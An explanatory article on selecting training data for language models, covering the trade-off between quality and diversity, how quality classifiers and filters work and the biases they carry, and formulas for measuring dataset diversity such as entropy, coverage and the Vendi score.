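# Diversity and quality in curating training data for machine learning models

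## What do quality and diversity mean for a training set, and why do they conflict?

Data curation means choosing and preparing the examples a machine learning model learns from. Curators nearly always have more examples than they can use, so they need a way to decide what to leave out. One approach is to score each example for quality and keep the best. Another is to choose examples that differ from one another, so that the model learns from many kinds of cases. Curators can seldom do both fully, because the highest-scoring examples tend to be alike.

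### How a model learns from data

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the model makes a prediction about an example, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the correct answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The training loss is a number that measures this error.

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is the smallest unit of text the model handles. It may be a byte, a character, a fragment of a word or something larger, depending on the software that splits the text (Albalak, Elazar et al., 2024, *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*). Curators count text in tokens.

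Language models usually train in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines pretraining as the initial stage, in which the model learns patterns from very large amounts of data. Pretraining takes more computing power than any other stage. Developers then fine-tune the model on additional data, either to suit it to one task or to make it more useful in general. A pretraining set may run to trillions of tokens, while a fine-tuning set may hold only a few thousand examples.

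Developers care more about how a model performs on new data than about its loss on the training data. They measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard scoring method. If a model is trained on one newspaper's archive, a test on other articles from that archive is in-distribution because it comes from the same source as the training data, while a test on legal contracts is out-of-distribution. Albalak and colleagues explain the difference in terms of density, meaning that a model generally does well on new examples of a kind that is common in its training set and can do poorly on others. A curator's choice of what to include therefore also determines which tests are out-of-distribution.

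### The pool and the budget

The candidate pool is all the items a curator may choose from, and the selection budget is the fixed number of items or tokens the chosen set may contain. For pretraining, the pool often begins with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Albalak and colleagues put its size in late 2023 at around 250 billion pages, or 11 petabytes, with three to five billion new pages added each month. Much of this is boilerplate, error messages and other useless text, and curators discard a great deal of it with simple rules before judging the rest more carefully.

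Even a cleaned pool can exceed the training budget. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its Olmo 3 family of open language models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, from a cleaned pool that *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts at 9 trillion. Every token takes computing time, so the budget usually reflects how much computing a developer can pay for.

### Quality belongs to one item

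A quality score is a number given to one item to predict its value for training. Albalak and colleagues divide every selection method into a utility function that gives each item a number and a selection mechanism that uses the number to decide whether to keep the item and sometimes how often to repeat it. A crude utility function gives 1 to a text of more than ten tokens and 0 otherwise. Another estimates how likely the text is to be a Wikipedia article.

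Curators often use a small trained model to rate the educational value of web pages, typically from 0 to 5. Keeping the pages that score above a threshold is called classifier-based quality filtering, while keeping the highest-scoring pages until the training set reaches its target size is called top-score selection.

Each of these calculations uses only the item being scored. Two copies of the same page in the pool therefore get the same score, and a rule based on the score alone gives no reason to keep one and drop the other.

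### Diversity belongs to the whole set

The diversity of a set is how much its items differ from one another on a stated axis, such as topic, wording or reasoning step. How much one item adds to that diversity depends on what else is in the set. A page about volcanoes adds a new topic to a set of recipes but not to a set of geology textbooks, although its quality score is the same in both cases.

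The distinction between quality and diversity is older than large language models. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) studied programs that summarise a group of news articles by picking sentences from them under a length limit. Each sentence should be relevant to the articles, which a program can judge one sentence at a time. The sentences should also differ from one another, since repetition uses up the limited length. *Discovering Valuable Items from Massive Data* (2015) states the same intuition more generally, that a new item adds less the more items like it the set already holds.

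The difference is easy to write down. If quality is the only concern, the value of a set S is a sum of the scores of its items,

f(S) = Σ m(v), for every item v in S,

and adding an item v always raises the total by m(v). *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026), a paper on choosing questions for benchmarks, contrasts such sums with functions that capture interactions among the selected items. In those, the gain from adding v, which is f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S), depends on S. Mathematicians call a function submodular if this gain never grows as S grows, and submodular functions are a common way to model diversity and coverage. Coverage is a related idea: how much of the pool, or of the range of cases that matter, lies close to some selected item.

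Curators can label items by topic to tell whether they are alike, but for large pools they often use embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item, and similar items have embeddings that are close together. *Measuring Data* (Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual comparison, cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings treated as arrows in space. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way. Formulas for the diversity of a whole dataset build on such comparisons.

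Ordinary deduplication removes copies of an item, often by matching runs of words. Semantic deduplication methods such as SemDeDup, which is covered in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), also remove items whose embeddings nearly coincide. Removing duplicates makes a set less repetitive, but it does not guarantee breadth. A pool with no duplicates may still consist almost entirely of pages about football. If those pages include encyclopaedia entries, match reports and forum arguments, the pool is varied in format but nearly uniform in topic. A claim that a dataset is diverse therefore means little unless it specifies what varies, such as topic or format.

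### A pool of six documents

Even a pool of six documents on three topics is enough to show the conflict. Each document has a quality score out of 5.

| Topic | Scores of its documents |
|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 4 |
| B | 3, 2 |
| C | 3 |

If a curator can keep only three documents, selecting the highest-scoring ones takes all of topic A. Their mean quality is 4.67, but the training set contains nothing about topics B or C. Taking the best document from each topic instead, with scores of 5, 3 and 3, covers all three topics but lowers the mean to 3.67.

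The second document on topic A adds 5 points to the total, the same as the first, and it adds no new topic. The better document on topic B adds only 3 points, but it adds a new topic if the set doesn't already contain the other B document. Its contribution to breadth depends on the rest of the set, so no fixed number can represent it.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Embarrassingly Simple Data Selection Strategy for Million-Scale Multi-Modal Instruction-Tuning* that choosing the examples with the highest scores on any single quality measure maximises the total score but does not penalise redundancy, so every selected example can come from one category. *ViCoR* (2026), a method for selecting medical images with questions and answers, includes a step to counter this redundancy because the highest-scoring cases may share common answer patterns or look alike.

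Researchers usually compare a selection method with a random set of the same size drawn from the same pool. Here there are 20 possible sets of three. Their mean quality averages 3.67, the mean of the whole pool. This happens to equal the figure for one document per topic, so a random draw gives up as much quality on average as that deliberate choice. But only 6 of the 20 sets cover all three topics, and 1 of the 20 consists entirely of topic A. *Spokes* (2026), which concerns pretraining data, compares its method with random sampling, semantic deduplication and quality filtering, all common baselines. A method that beats the random set has found better data at that size, but the reason may be unclear. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Selection Pays for Itself*, point out that the gain could come from less redundancy, higher quality or a closer match to the target task.

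### Where the conflict comes from

The conflict depends on the size of the budget. The next table compares two ways of filling budgets of one to six from the same pool, either taking the top-scoring documents or covering as many topics as possible with the best documents available.

| Budget | Top-score selection | Widest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mean 5.00, 1 topic | mean 5.00, 1 topic |
| 2 | mean 5.00, 1 topic | mean 4.00, 2 topics |
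| 3 | mean 4.67, 1 topic | mean 3.67, 3 topics |
| 4 | mean 4.25, 2 topics | mean 4.00, 3 topics |
| 5 | mean 4.00, 3 topics | mean 4.00, 3 topics |
| 6 | mean 3.67, 3 topics | mean 3.67, 3 topics |

With five places, the ranking reaches topics B and C, and the two methods choose the same documents. With six, both methods choose every document.

Whether quality and diversity conflict also depends on how the scores are distributed across topics. If A, B and C each had exactly one document scoring 5, a curator choosing three documents could take the best three and cover every topic. Real scores are seldom so even. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) sampled 20,000 web documents from each of 26 subject domains and scored them with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, a widely used model for rating educational value. Science was among the highest-scoring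 domains. Filtering at the standard thresholds of 3 or 4 leaves far more text from some domains than from others. According to the paper, this skew is not in itself a mistake, but it may become one if the developer needs a domain that scores low.

Quality and diversity would not conflict if a curator had enough computing power to train on the whole pool and no document in it did any harm. Albalak and colleagues warn that training on all available text may be neither optimal nor feasible, given how much its quality varies. Even a developer with the computing power to train on every document still has to decide how often to repeat each part of the pool, and repetition shifts the balance among topics just as excluding documents does.

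A curator can't tell from this arithmetic which set of three would train the better model. The case for taking all three documents from topic A assumes that the model learns more from a document scoring 4 than from one scoring 3, even after it has seen two others on the same topic. This case is strongest when the developer knows that the model will work on topic A. Albalak and colleagues use the term "distribution matching" for selecting data that resemble the intended use. The case for one document per topic assumes that the third document on A largely repeats the first two, or that users will ask about B and C. It fails if the lower-scoring documents are bad. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) takes a position between these, at least for pretraining. It treats quality filtering mainly as a way to remove bad data at scale, and advises against selecting a tiny elite set because such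 sets lack diversity. On that view, a curator would want to know whether a score of 3 marks a poor document or an ordinary one, which the ranking alone doesn't show.

### Where curators face the choice

The most familiar case is filtering a web crawl. A curator who raises the quality threshold from 3 to 4 also changes the mix of subjects, perhaps unintentionally, because the higher threshold removes more pages from some domains than from others.

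Other curators set the mix directly with a domain mixture, which fixes the share of the training set that comes from each topic, source or format. Wang and colleagues describe how early pretraining sets consisted mostly of web pages and Wikipedia, later ones added books and academic text, and more recent ones give a larger share to code and mathematics. A mixture does not determine which documents to take within each domain, so it combines easily with a quality score. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts web pages into 576 pairs of topic and format, uses the mixture to set how many tokens each domain supplies, and then applies the quality filter separately within each domain, so the threshold in effect varies between domains. In the six-document pool, giving A, B and C equal shares and then taking the top-scoring documents from each would produce the set with one document per topic. For Olmo 3,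 Ettinger and colleagues divided web text into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, and used the resulting 480 subsets to control the mixture.

Fine-tuning involves far fewer candidates, so a curator can score each one more slowly and carefully. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) describes a procedure for choosing 1,024 records from an eligible pool of 38,382, where each record shows an AI program carrying out a coding task step by step. The procedure picks records in order of quality score, within limits. The first pass takes at most one record per task. The second gives priority to software repositories not yet in the set, and the last fills the remaining places by score, with no task allowed more than 30 records, or about 3% of the set. Without that cap, a few tasks with many high-scoring records could crowd out the rest.

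## How is the quality of one item scored, and what does the score miss?

Ranking web pages by quality requires a score for every page in the pool, so each score has to take little compute. Some curators use hand-written rules, and others use how well a language model predicts the text. Many now train small classifiers, either on ratings from a large model or on examples of text they trust. Each method depends on some idea of what good text looks like, and that idea affects which kinds of text are left out of the training set.

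### Hand-written rules

A hand-written rule checks the form of a page and gives a pass or a fail. The rules used to build C4, a dataset from a 2019 web crawl, remove lines that do not end in punctuation, pages that are too short, and pages that contain a curly bracket, which is usually a sign of computer code.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, tested these rules while building FineWeb, a set of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. They trained small language models on differently filtered text and compared the benchmark scores. The punctuation rule gave the largest gain of any single C4 rule on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage, but it also removed about 30% of all tokens. To find rules that removed less text, they computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of the same crawl snapshot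 and looked for values that were more common in the worse one. This gave 16 candidate rules, and they kept three after test training runs. The new punctuation rule drops a page only if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, which removes about 10% of tokens. Together the three rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

Filtering rules that suit ordinary prose can fail badly on other text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training data for Beam, an open-weight language model. Before filtering, the company sorted web pages into mathematics, code, other science and engineering, and general text, and gave each group its own rules. It then found that a standard set of rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens it had kept in each technical group, or about 1.8 trillion in all. Since the company's own filters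 had already passed this text, the figure shows how much the two sets of rules disagree, but doesn't by itself show which is right.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ).

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. The cc_net pipeline, an early tool for cleaning Common Crawl, scores pages with a simple model trained on Wikipedia and keeps those with low perplexity. Garbled text gets a high perplexity, but so can a clear page whose wording is unlike an encyclopaedia's.

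Some developers now use perplexity alongside other scores. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French language models, sorted French web text by perplexity into head, middle and tail bands, with head the best. A classifier then labelled each page as low, medium or high quality. From the head band, the developers kept 290 billion tokens of high-quality text and 98 billion of medium-quality text. They also kept 327 billion tokens of high-quality text from the middle band. A filter that accepted only the head band would have lost nearly half of the text they kept.

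### Ratings copied into a small classifier

A large language model can judge the content of a page, but running one over billions of pages costs too much. *TBDFiltering* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, in which the large model rates a sample of pages and a much smaller model learns to predict those ratings and scores the rest.

To build the FineWeb-Edu classifier, Penedo and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large open model, to rate 460,000 random pages for educational value from 0 to 5. A page's score is the sum of the points it earns, including the first for some basic information on an educational topic, the third for suiting school use and introducing key concepts from the curriculum, and the fifth for being outstanding for teaching. They also told the model to think of grade-school and middle-school knowledge, because they did not want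 it to favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses the same scale and changes the prompt only by adding information about the language.

The team then fitted a linear regression on 410,000 of the rated pages to predict each page's rating from its embedding. On the other 50,000, the regression was used as a classifier with a threshold of 3, and its decisions matched the large model's with an F1 score of 82%. (F1 combines the share of the classifier's selections that the large model also selected with the share of the large model's selections that the classifier found.) Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU hours, and the threshold of 3 kept 1.3 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens.

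Training on the filtered data improved scores on tests of school and academic knowledge. For a model with 1.71 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens, accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Both benchmarks cover the kind of material that the rating prompt scores highly, so part of the gain probably comes from that overlap. Penedo and colleagues chose a cutoff of 3 as the best compromise between performance on these benchmarks and on others, such as HellaSwag.

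### Classifiers trained against a trusted set

The other common kind of classifier needs no ratings. The curator collects some trusted text and trains a model to tell it apart from the raw pool. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in 2020, with Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from Reddit as the trusted set. *The Pile* (2021) did the same but trusted only the Reddit-linked pages. Its filter could keep between 6% and 59% of documents depending on one setting, and *The Pile* used a setting that kept 24%. The classifier from *DataComp-LM* (2024), usually called the DCLM classifier, was trained on 200,000 trusted documents and 200,000 web pages. The trusted documents came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic set of instructions and responses, and from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

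*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* sets out the procedure in four steps:

1. Embed. Turn every document in the trusted set and the raw pool into an embedding, which in the paper's experiments is a list of 384 numbers.
2. Train. Take equal numbers of documents from each set and fit a logistic regression, a simple classifier that predicts which set a document came from.
3. Score. Run the classifier on the raw pool. Each document gets a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that it came from the trusted set.
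4. Keep. Rank the documents by score and keep the top fraction k.

The resulting score only partly measures resemblance to the trusted set, as a short derivation shows. People often describe it as a measure of that resemblance, as *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) does for the DCLM score.

Let T(x) be the probability of drawing document x from the trusted set, and R(x) the probability of drawing it from the raw pool. The classifier trains on equal numbers from each, so before it looks at the document the odds are even. If the classifier is as accurate as possible, Bayes' rule gives its score as

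s(x) = T(x) / (T(x) + R(x)).

Dividing top and bottom by R(x), and writing r(x) for the ratio T(x)/R(x), gives

s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1).

This score rises with r(x), so ranking documents by score gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio. Training on unequal numbers of trusted and raw documents would change the scores but not the order. A document ranks high if it is likely under the trusted set and unlikely under the raw pool.

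An invented example makes the difference visible. Suppose the trusted set and the raw pool contain three kinds of page.

| Kind of page | Share of trusted set | Share of raw pool | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday explanation | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.83 |
| Worked physics answer | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 0.95 |
| Everything else | 40% | 89.5% | 0.45 | 0.31 |

Everyday explanations are the most typical pages in the trusted set, but the physics answers rank first because the web has so few of them. A curator who keeps the top 0.5% of the pool gets only physics answers. A curator who keeps the top 10.5% gets both kinds, but in the raw pool's ratio of 20 explanations to every physics answer, rather than the trusted set's ratio of five to one.

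A classifier's definition of quality depends on the raw pool as much as on the trusted set. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) replaced random web pages in the classifier's training data with pages that a first classifier had placed between the 50th and 75th percentiles, which were typically fluent but of little use. The new classifier could no longer do well just by spotting gibberish, and the change improved results for French and Spanish.

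### Stricter filters, better benchmarks and a worse fit

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025, revised by June 2026) tested how this ranking affects trained models, using the large web dataset RedPajama-V2 as the raw pool and five different trusted sets. Three were collections of general knowledge or of instructions with answers, one was mathematical web text (OpenWebMath), and the last was ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC benchmark. For each trusted set, the study trained language models with 350 million parameters on the top-scoring fraction of the pool, and repeated this for many fraction sizes. Every fraction contained enough text to train without repetition, which could have confounded the results. The study then measured the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy and, separately, their loss on the trusted set.

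Stricter filtering usually raised accuracy, but with OpenWebMath accuracy dipped at the strictest settings, perhaps because the selected text had become too specialised. Loss on the trusted set fell steadily only when that set was ARC-Easy. For the other four trusted sets, loss fell at first as the filter tightened and then rose. With two of these, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

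The researchers' explanation for the U-shaped loss curve is that the classifier in effect filters the trusted set too. They scored the documents in KnowledgePile with the classifier and divided them into ten groups by score. As the filter tightened, loss on the top-scoring tenth fell steadily, while loss on the bottom tenth rose sharply. Averaging all ten groups produced the U, whereas loss should have kept falling if the filter simply found text like the trusted set. The top tenth also lay closer to ARC-Easy in embedding space, which would explain how accuracy could improve while the overall fit got worse. In the invented example, a model trained only on physics answers would do well on a physics test and badly on most of the trusted set.

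Importance sampling, an alternative to the classifier, resamples the pool so that its mixture matches the trusted set. With OpenOrca as the trusted set, it gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did but a smaller gain in benchmark accuracy. When ARC-Easy was both the trusted set and the test, importance sampling did better. So importance sampling works well when the trusted set is the task itself, but a curator with a more general trusted set may do better with the classifier.

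In another experiment they used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the pool, and treated this much larger set as a plentiful supply of trusted text. A model trained directly on it reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a second classifier with this set as the trusted text and used it to select the top 1% of the pool. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8%. They conclude that filtered data can beat the trusted set even when trusted data is plentiful. The trusted set was itself filtered web text, though, so the result is weak evidence of how filtered pages would compare with an equally large collection of carefully edited writing.

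It is less clear that the classifier favours the better part of a trusted set. The paper argues that trusted documents resembling the web are probably worse, because the web is noisy. But they may just be of a common kind, and a ratio lowers a page's score for that, however good the page is. When *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) rebuilt a classifier like DCLM's, one of the lowest-ranked pages was a readable news item about a fashion label that had set aside $10,000 for medical supplies. Short news items are common on the web and rare among forum explanations and instruction data, so a ratio would be expected to give them low scores.

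The paper tested whether the score measures cleanness. If it does, a model trained on higher-scoring text should predict lower-scoring text better than a model trained on that lower-scoring text, because clean data is easier to learn from. This mostly held when the researchers deliberately made text dirty by shuffling its tokens, but not when they grouped pages by classifier score. Pages with average scores did better than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%, and the researchers suggest that the average groups may have been more diverse. This gives curators a reason to doubt that the highest-scoring pages are the best training data. However, the models were small, and most of the accuracy results come from one benchmark.

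### Style and form

A classifier uses whatever features separate its training examples, and some have little to do with content. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, documents in OpenOrca were shorter than those in the web pool, and the classifier learned to give short documents higher scores. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca examples did not remove the bias. It disappeared only when the researchers also matched the lengths of the web documents.

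Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested whether classifiers trained on a large model's ratings are biased towards style. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and told a language model to rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article without changing the information. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two classifiers from Nvidia.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages newly passing a threshold of 3 |
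|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column follows the paper's detailed results. The paper's abstract gives FineWeb-Edu about 7%, but the detailed results assign that figure to NemoCurator Mixtral. FineWeb-Edu's average moved least, but at the stricter threshold of 4 it still let through about 1% of the rewritten pages. The mean score rose in all 26 subject domains. Some of the rise may be deserved, since a reorganised page can be easier to learn from, and a language model asked to change only the presentation may also change the content. But the facts were supposed to stay the same, so a rise this large means the score partly measures layout and tone.

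The bias seems to begin with the language model's ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three people rate each of 100 documents using the same criteria as the model, and the human scores averaged 0.77 points lower. This gap does not estimate the error across the web, because the researchers chose documents whose classifier scores rose most after rewriting. The raters were master's students on a language-processing course, and another group might have scored differently.

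Turki and colleagues trained a classifier only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, and used it to score French web pages. Its ranking agreed closely with that of a classifier trained on French (a rank correlation of 0.88). A one-billion-parameter model trained on the French text selected by the Nordic classifier had a higher average accuracy than one trained on the French classifier's selection. Turki and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the Nordic classifier learned something general about good writing or only the formatting shared by the trusted sets in every language, such as the layout of questions and answers.

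Reflection AI's tests suggest that better labels help. The company tested classifiers on a small set of pages with clear quality labels, chosen to expose known weaknesses, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. It measured each classifier by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen good page outscores a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. FineWeb-Edu scored 0.52 and DCLM 0.65, while a classifier that the company trained on its own labels scored 0.91. The difficult test set makes the public classifiers look worse than they would on ordinary pages, and the company's classifier had the advantage of labels made to the company's own standard. The training results are stronger evidence. The company trained models on the same English web text, using each classifier to choose which pages to repeat. Models trained with DCLM's classifier would have needed 1.35 times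 as much computing on average to match those trained with the company's.

### Topics

A bias that looks small on one page can change the make-up of a whole corpus. Penedo and colleagues compared 50,000 pages from FineWeb with 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu. The classifier had greatly increased the share of education, history, culture and politics, and had reduced business, law, entertainment, travel and property. *CuraWeb* (2026) compared equal samples of 50 million documents and found that science made up 19% of FineWeb-Edu and health 17.6%. A figure in the paper on QuaDMix, a method that combines quality scores with diversity, shows a similar shift in topics after filtering.

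When a classifier learns from a trusted set, the shift depends on that set. *AboutMe* (2024) found that classifiers trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news and media sites, while a classifier trained on Wikipedia itself gave high scores to subjects that Wikipedia covers well, such as entertainment and science. The paper suggests that such filters may be selecting for topic as much as for quality. The ratio would lead us to expect this, since a topic that is common in the trusted set and rare on the web raises a page's score regardless of the page's quality.

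Filtering does not have to narrow a corpus this much. *CuraWeb* reports that its filtering and deduplication hardly changed the spread of documents across domains. Its final stage then deliberately shifted the mixture towards subjects such as health and science.

A narrower corpus can also make a worse model. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) applied increasingly strict filtering to Common Crawl, using a classifier whose trusted set was pages linked from Reddit. Past a certain point, the share of text resembling books or biomedical abstracts fell sharply. Scores then dropped on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a story passage, and on PubmedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Each score dropped only after the related text became scarce, which is consistent with the lost text causing the drops, but the paper examined only one classifier.

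### Whose writing passes

Who wrote the trusted set also affects whose writing passes the filter. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 quality filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 US high schools. Among opinion pieces, an article wholly about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and first- or second-person pronouns lowered the score by about 5 points. Newspapers from larger schools, and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas, scored higher on average.

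Each social factor had a modest effect. Doubling local home values was associated with a rise of about one percentage point, and all the factors together accounted for 14% of the variation between schools. Gururangan and colleagues also found that the scores did not match other ideas of quality. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets had the same distribution of scores. For essays from an English-language exam, the question a candidate answered predicted the score far better than the examiner's mark did.

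That study measured place, wealth and topic, but did not measure dialect directly. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) later tested 16 automatic filters for language identification, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of web pages in African American Language and White Mainstream English, the paper's names for the two varieties. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American Language pages. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their trusted sets, so using Wikipedia as a reference does not always disadvantage the dialect. The study also found that African American Language made up about 0.03% of documents in a sample of FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtyfold drop.

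These counts depend on software that guesses a page's dialect and was built from Twitter posts. Deas and colleagues showed some of the flagged pages from C4 to three native speakers, who found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names, which a good filter should remove. Some of the gap between the two groups of pages may therefore come from filters correctly removing such lists.

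Without relying on this software, Penedo and colleagues measured how well models trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu predicted text from many sources. The FineWeb-Edu model generally did better on Wikipedia, academic papers and code, while the FineWeb model did better on Reddit and on tweets in African American English. Most of the 16 filters scored transcripts of everyday conversation above lyrics and tweets, but such transcripts are seldom available online, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

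## How is the diversity of a whole dataset measured?

Filtering a corpus for quality may also make it less diverse, and measuring that loss requires a metric for the whole dataset. Researchers have not agreed on one. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) collected 21 formulas that use only embeddings. They found that the same formula appears under different names, and that "Remote-Clique" means a sum of distances in one paper and an average in another.

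Some of the confusion arises because the word "diversity" covers several properties. Su and colleagues separate them with a framework that Andy Stirling published in 2007, drawing on ecology, economics and studies of technology. Variety is the number of kinds in a set, balance is how evenly the items are divided among the kinds, and disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. The six-document pool used earlier has a variety of three because it covers three topics. It is unbalanced because topic A has three documents and topic C has only one. Its disparity depends on what the topics are, since football, rugby and cricket are more alike than football, chemistry and opera.

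### Entropy over topics or word pairs

The simplest measures need only labels or words. If every document has a topic label, and p_t is the share of documents on topic t, the entropy of the set is

H = −Σ p_t log p_t, summed over all topics.

The entropy H is 0 when all documents are on one topic, and grows as the number of topics increases and their shares become more even. Friedman and Dieng (2022) explain in *The Vendi Score* that ecologists use the exponential of the entropy as the effective number of species in a population. Ten equally common species give an effective number of 10, and a single species gives 1. The six-document pool has shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so H is 1.01 and the effective number of topics is exp(1.01), or 2.75.

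The same formula works on pairs of neighbouring words, with p as each pair's share of all the pairs in the text. This needs no labels, but it measures only wording. Ten paraphrases of one fact score higher than ten copies of it because they contain more distinct pairs, and randomly shuffled text would score higher still.

Topic entropy ignores disparity, so equal shares of football, rugby and cricket score the same as equal shares of football, chemistry and opera. The score also depends on how finely the labels divide the topics. Where labels are missing, a curator can cluster the embeddings and compute entropy over the clusters, but the chosen number of clusters then sets the maximum score.

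### Distances between embeddings

With embeddings, a curator can skip the labels and measure how far apart the items lie. The commonest choice is the mean distance over all pairs,

D = (2 / (n(n − 1))) Σ d_ij, summed over pairs i < j,

where n is the number of items and d_ij is usually 1 minus the cosine similarity of items i and j.

*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) shows how mean pairwise distance can mislead, using 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. Placing four points at each corner gives a mean distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while arranging the points in an even grid across the square gives only 0.71. A curator who maximised mean distance would therefore select duplicates at the extremes and nothing in between.

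The mean distance also levels off as the number of groups grows. If a set consists of m equal-sized groups, with distance 0 within a group and 1 between groups, the mean distance is about 1 − 1/m. Going from two groups to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from eight to sixteen raises it only from 0.88 to 0.94.

Another version averages the distance from each item to its nearest neighbour:

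N = (1/n) Σ min d_ij, where the minimum runs over all j other than i.

This penalises crowding, but exact copies distort it badly. If 16 points form eight pairs of duplicates spread over the square, every point has a neighbour at distance 0, so N is 0. Mironov and Prokhorenkova compare this set with one that has 15 points piled in one corner and a single point elsewhere. The second set scores above 0, so it ranks as more diverse.

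### Coverage of the pool

A coverage measure compares the selected set S with the candidate pool P. It takes each pool item, finds the nearest selected item and averages the distances:

C(S) = (1/|P|) Σ min d(p, s), summed over every p in P, with the minimum over every s in S.

A lower value is better, and 0 means that every pool item coincides with a selected item. The formula is one of the two terms in the Chamfer distance, which Su and colleagues trace to work on comparing point clouds. The other term averages the distances from S to P, and it is always 0 when S comes from P.

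Coverage is a useful measure only if the pool is worth covering. If half the pool is spam, half the terms in the sum come from spam, and a selection that excludes it scores poorly. Coverage also ignores how many selected items fall in each region, so a set with 90 documents on one topic and five on each of two others covers the three topics as well as an even split does.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi score to keep the ecologists' effective number while replacing species labels with degrees of similarity. The name is short for von Neumann diversity, after a formula in quantum mechanics. Computing the score takes four steps.

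1. Similarity matrix. Compare every pair of items with a similarity function and write the results in a square table K, so that K_ij is the similarity of items i and j. Each item has a similarity of 1 to itself.
2. Eigenvalues. Divide K by n and find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result. If multiplying a matrix by some list of numbers gives the same list scaled by a factor, that factor is an eigenvalue. For suitable similarity functions, including cosine similarity, the eigenvalues of K/n are never negative and add up to 1. They can therefore take the place of topic shares.
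3. Entropy. Compute −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ, counting 0 log 0 as 0.
4. Exponential. Take the exponential of the entropy:

Vendi(S) = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

For the six-document pool, let similarity be 1 within a topic and 0 across topics. Choosing two documents from A and one from B gives a matrix K with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying by K/3 scales the list (1, 1, 0) by 2/3, (0, 0, 1) by 1/3 and (1, −1, 0) by 0, so the eigenvalues of K/3 are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The entropy is −(2/3) log(2/3) − (1/3) log(1/3) = 0.64, and its exponential is 1.89.

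The next table adds the two other kinds of selection, along with the mean distance and the coverage distance, where distance is 1 minus similarity.

| Documents chosen | Eigenvalues of K/3 | Entropy | Vendi score | Mean distance | Coverage distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three from A | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two from A, one from B | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.64 | 1.89 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| One from each topic | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

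With this all-or-nothing similarity, the Vendi score equals the effective number of topics. It differs from topic entropy when some similarities fall between 0 and 1. For example, if topics B and C had a similarity of 0.5, a set with one document from each of the three topics would have a Vendi score of 2.75 instead of 3.

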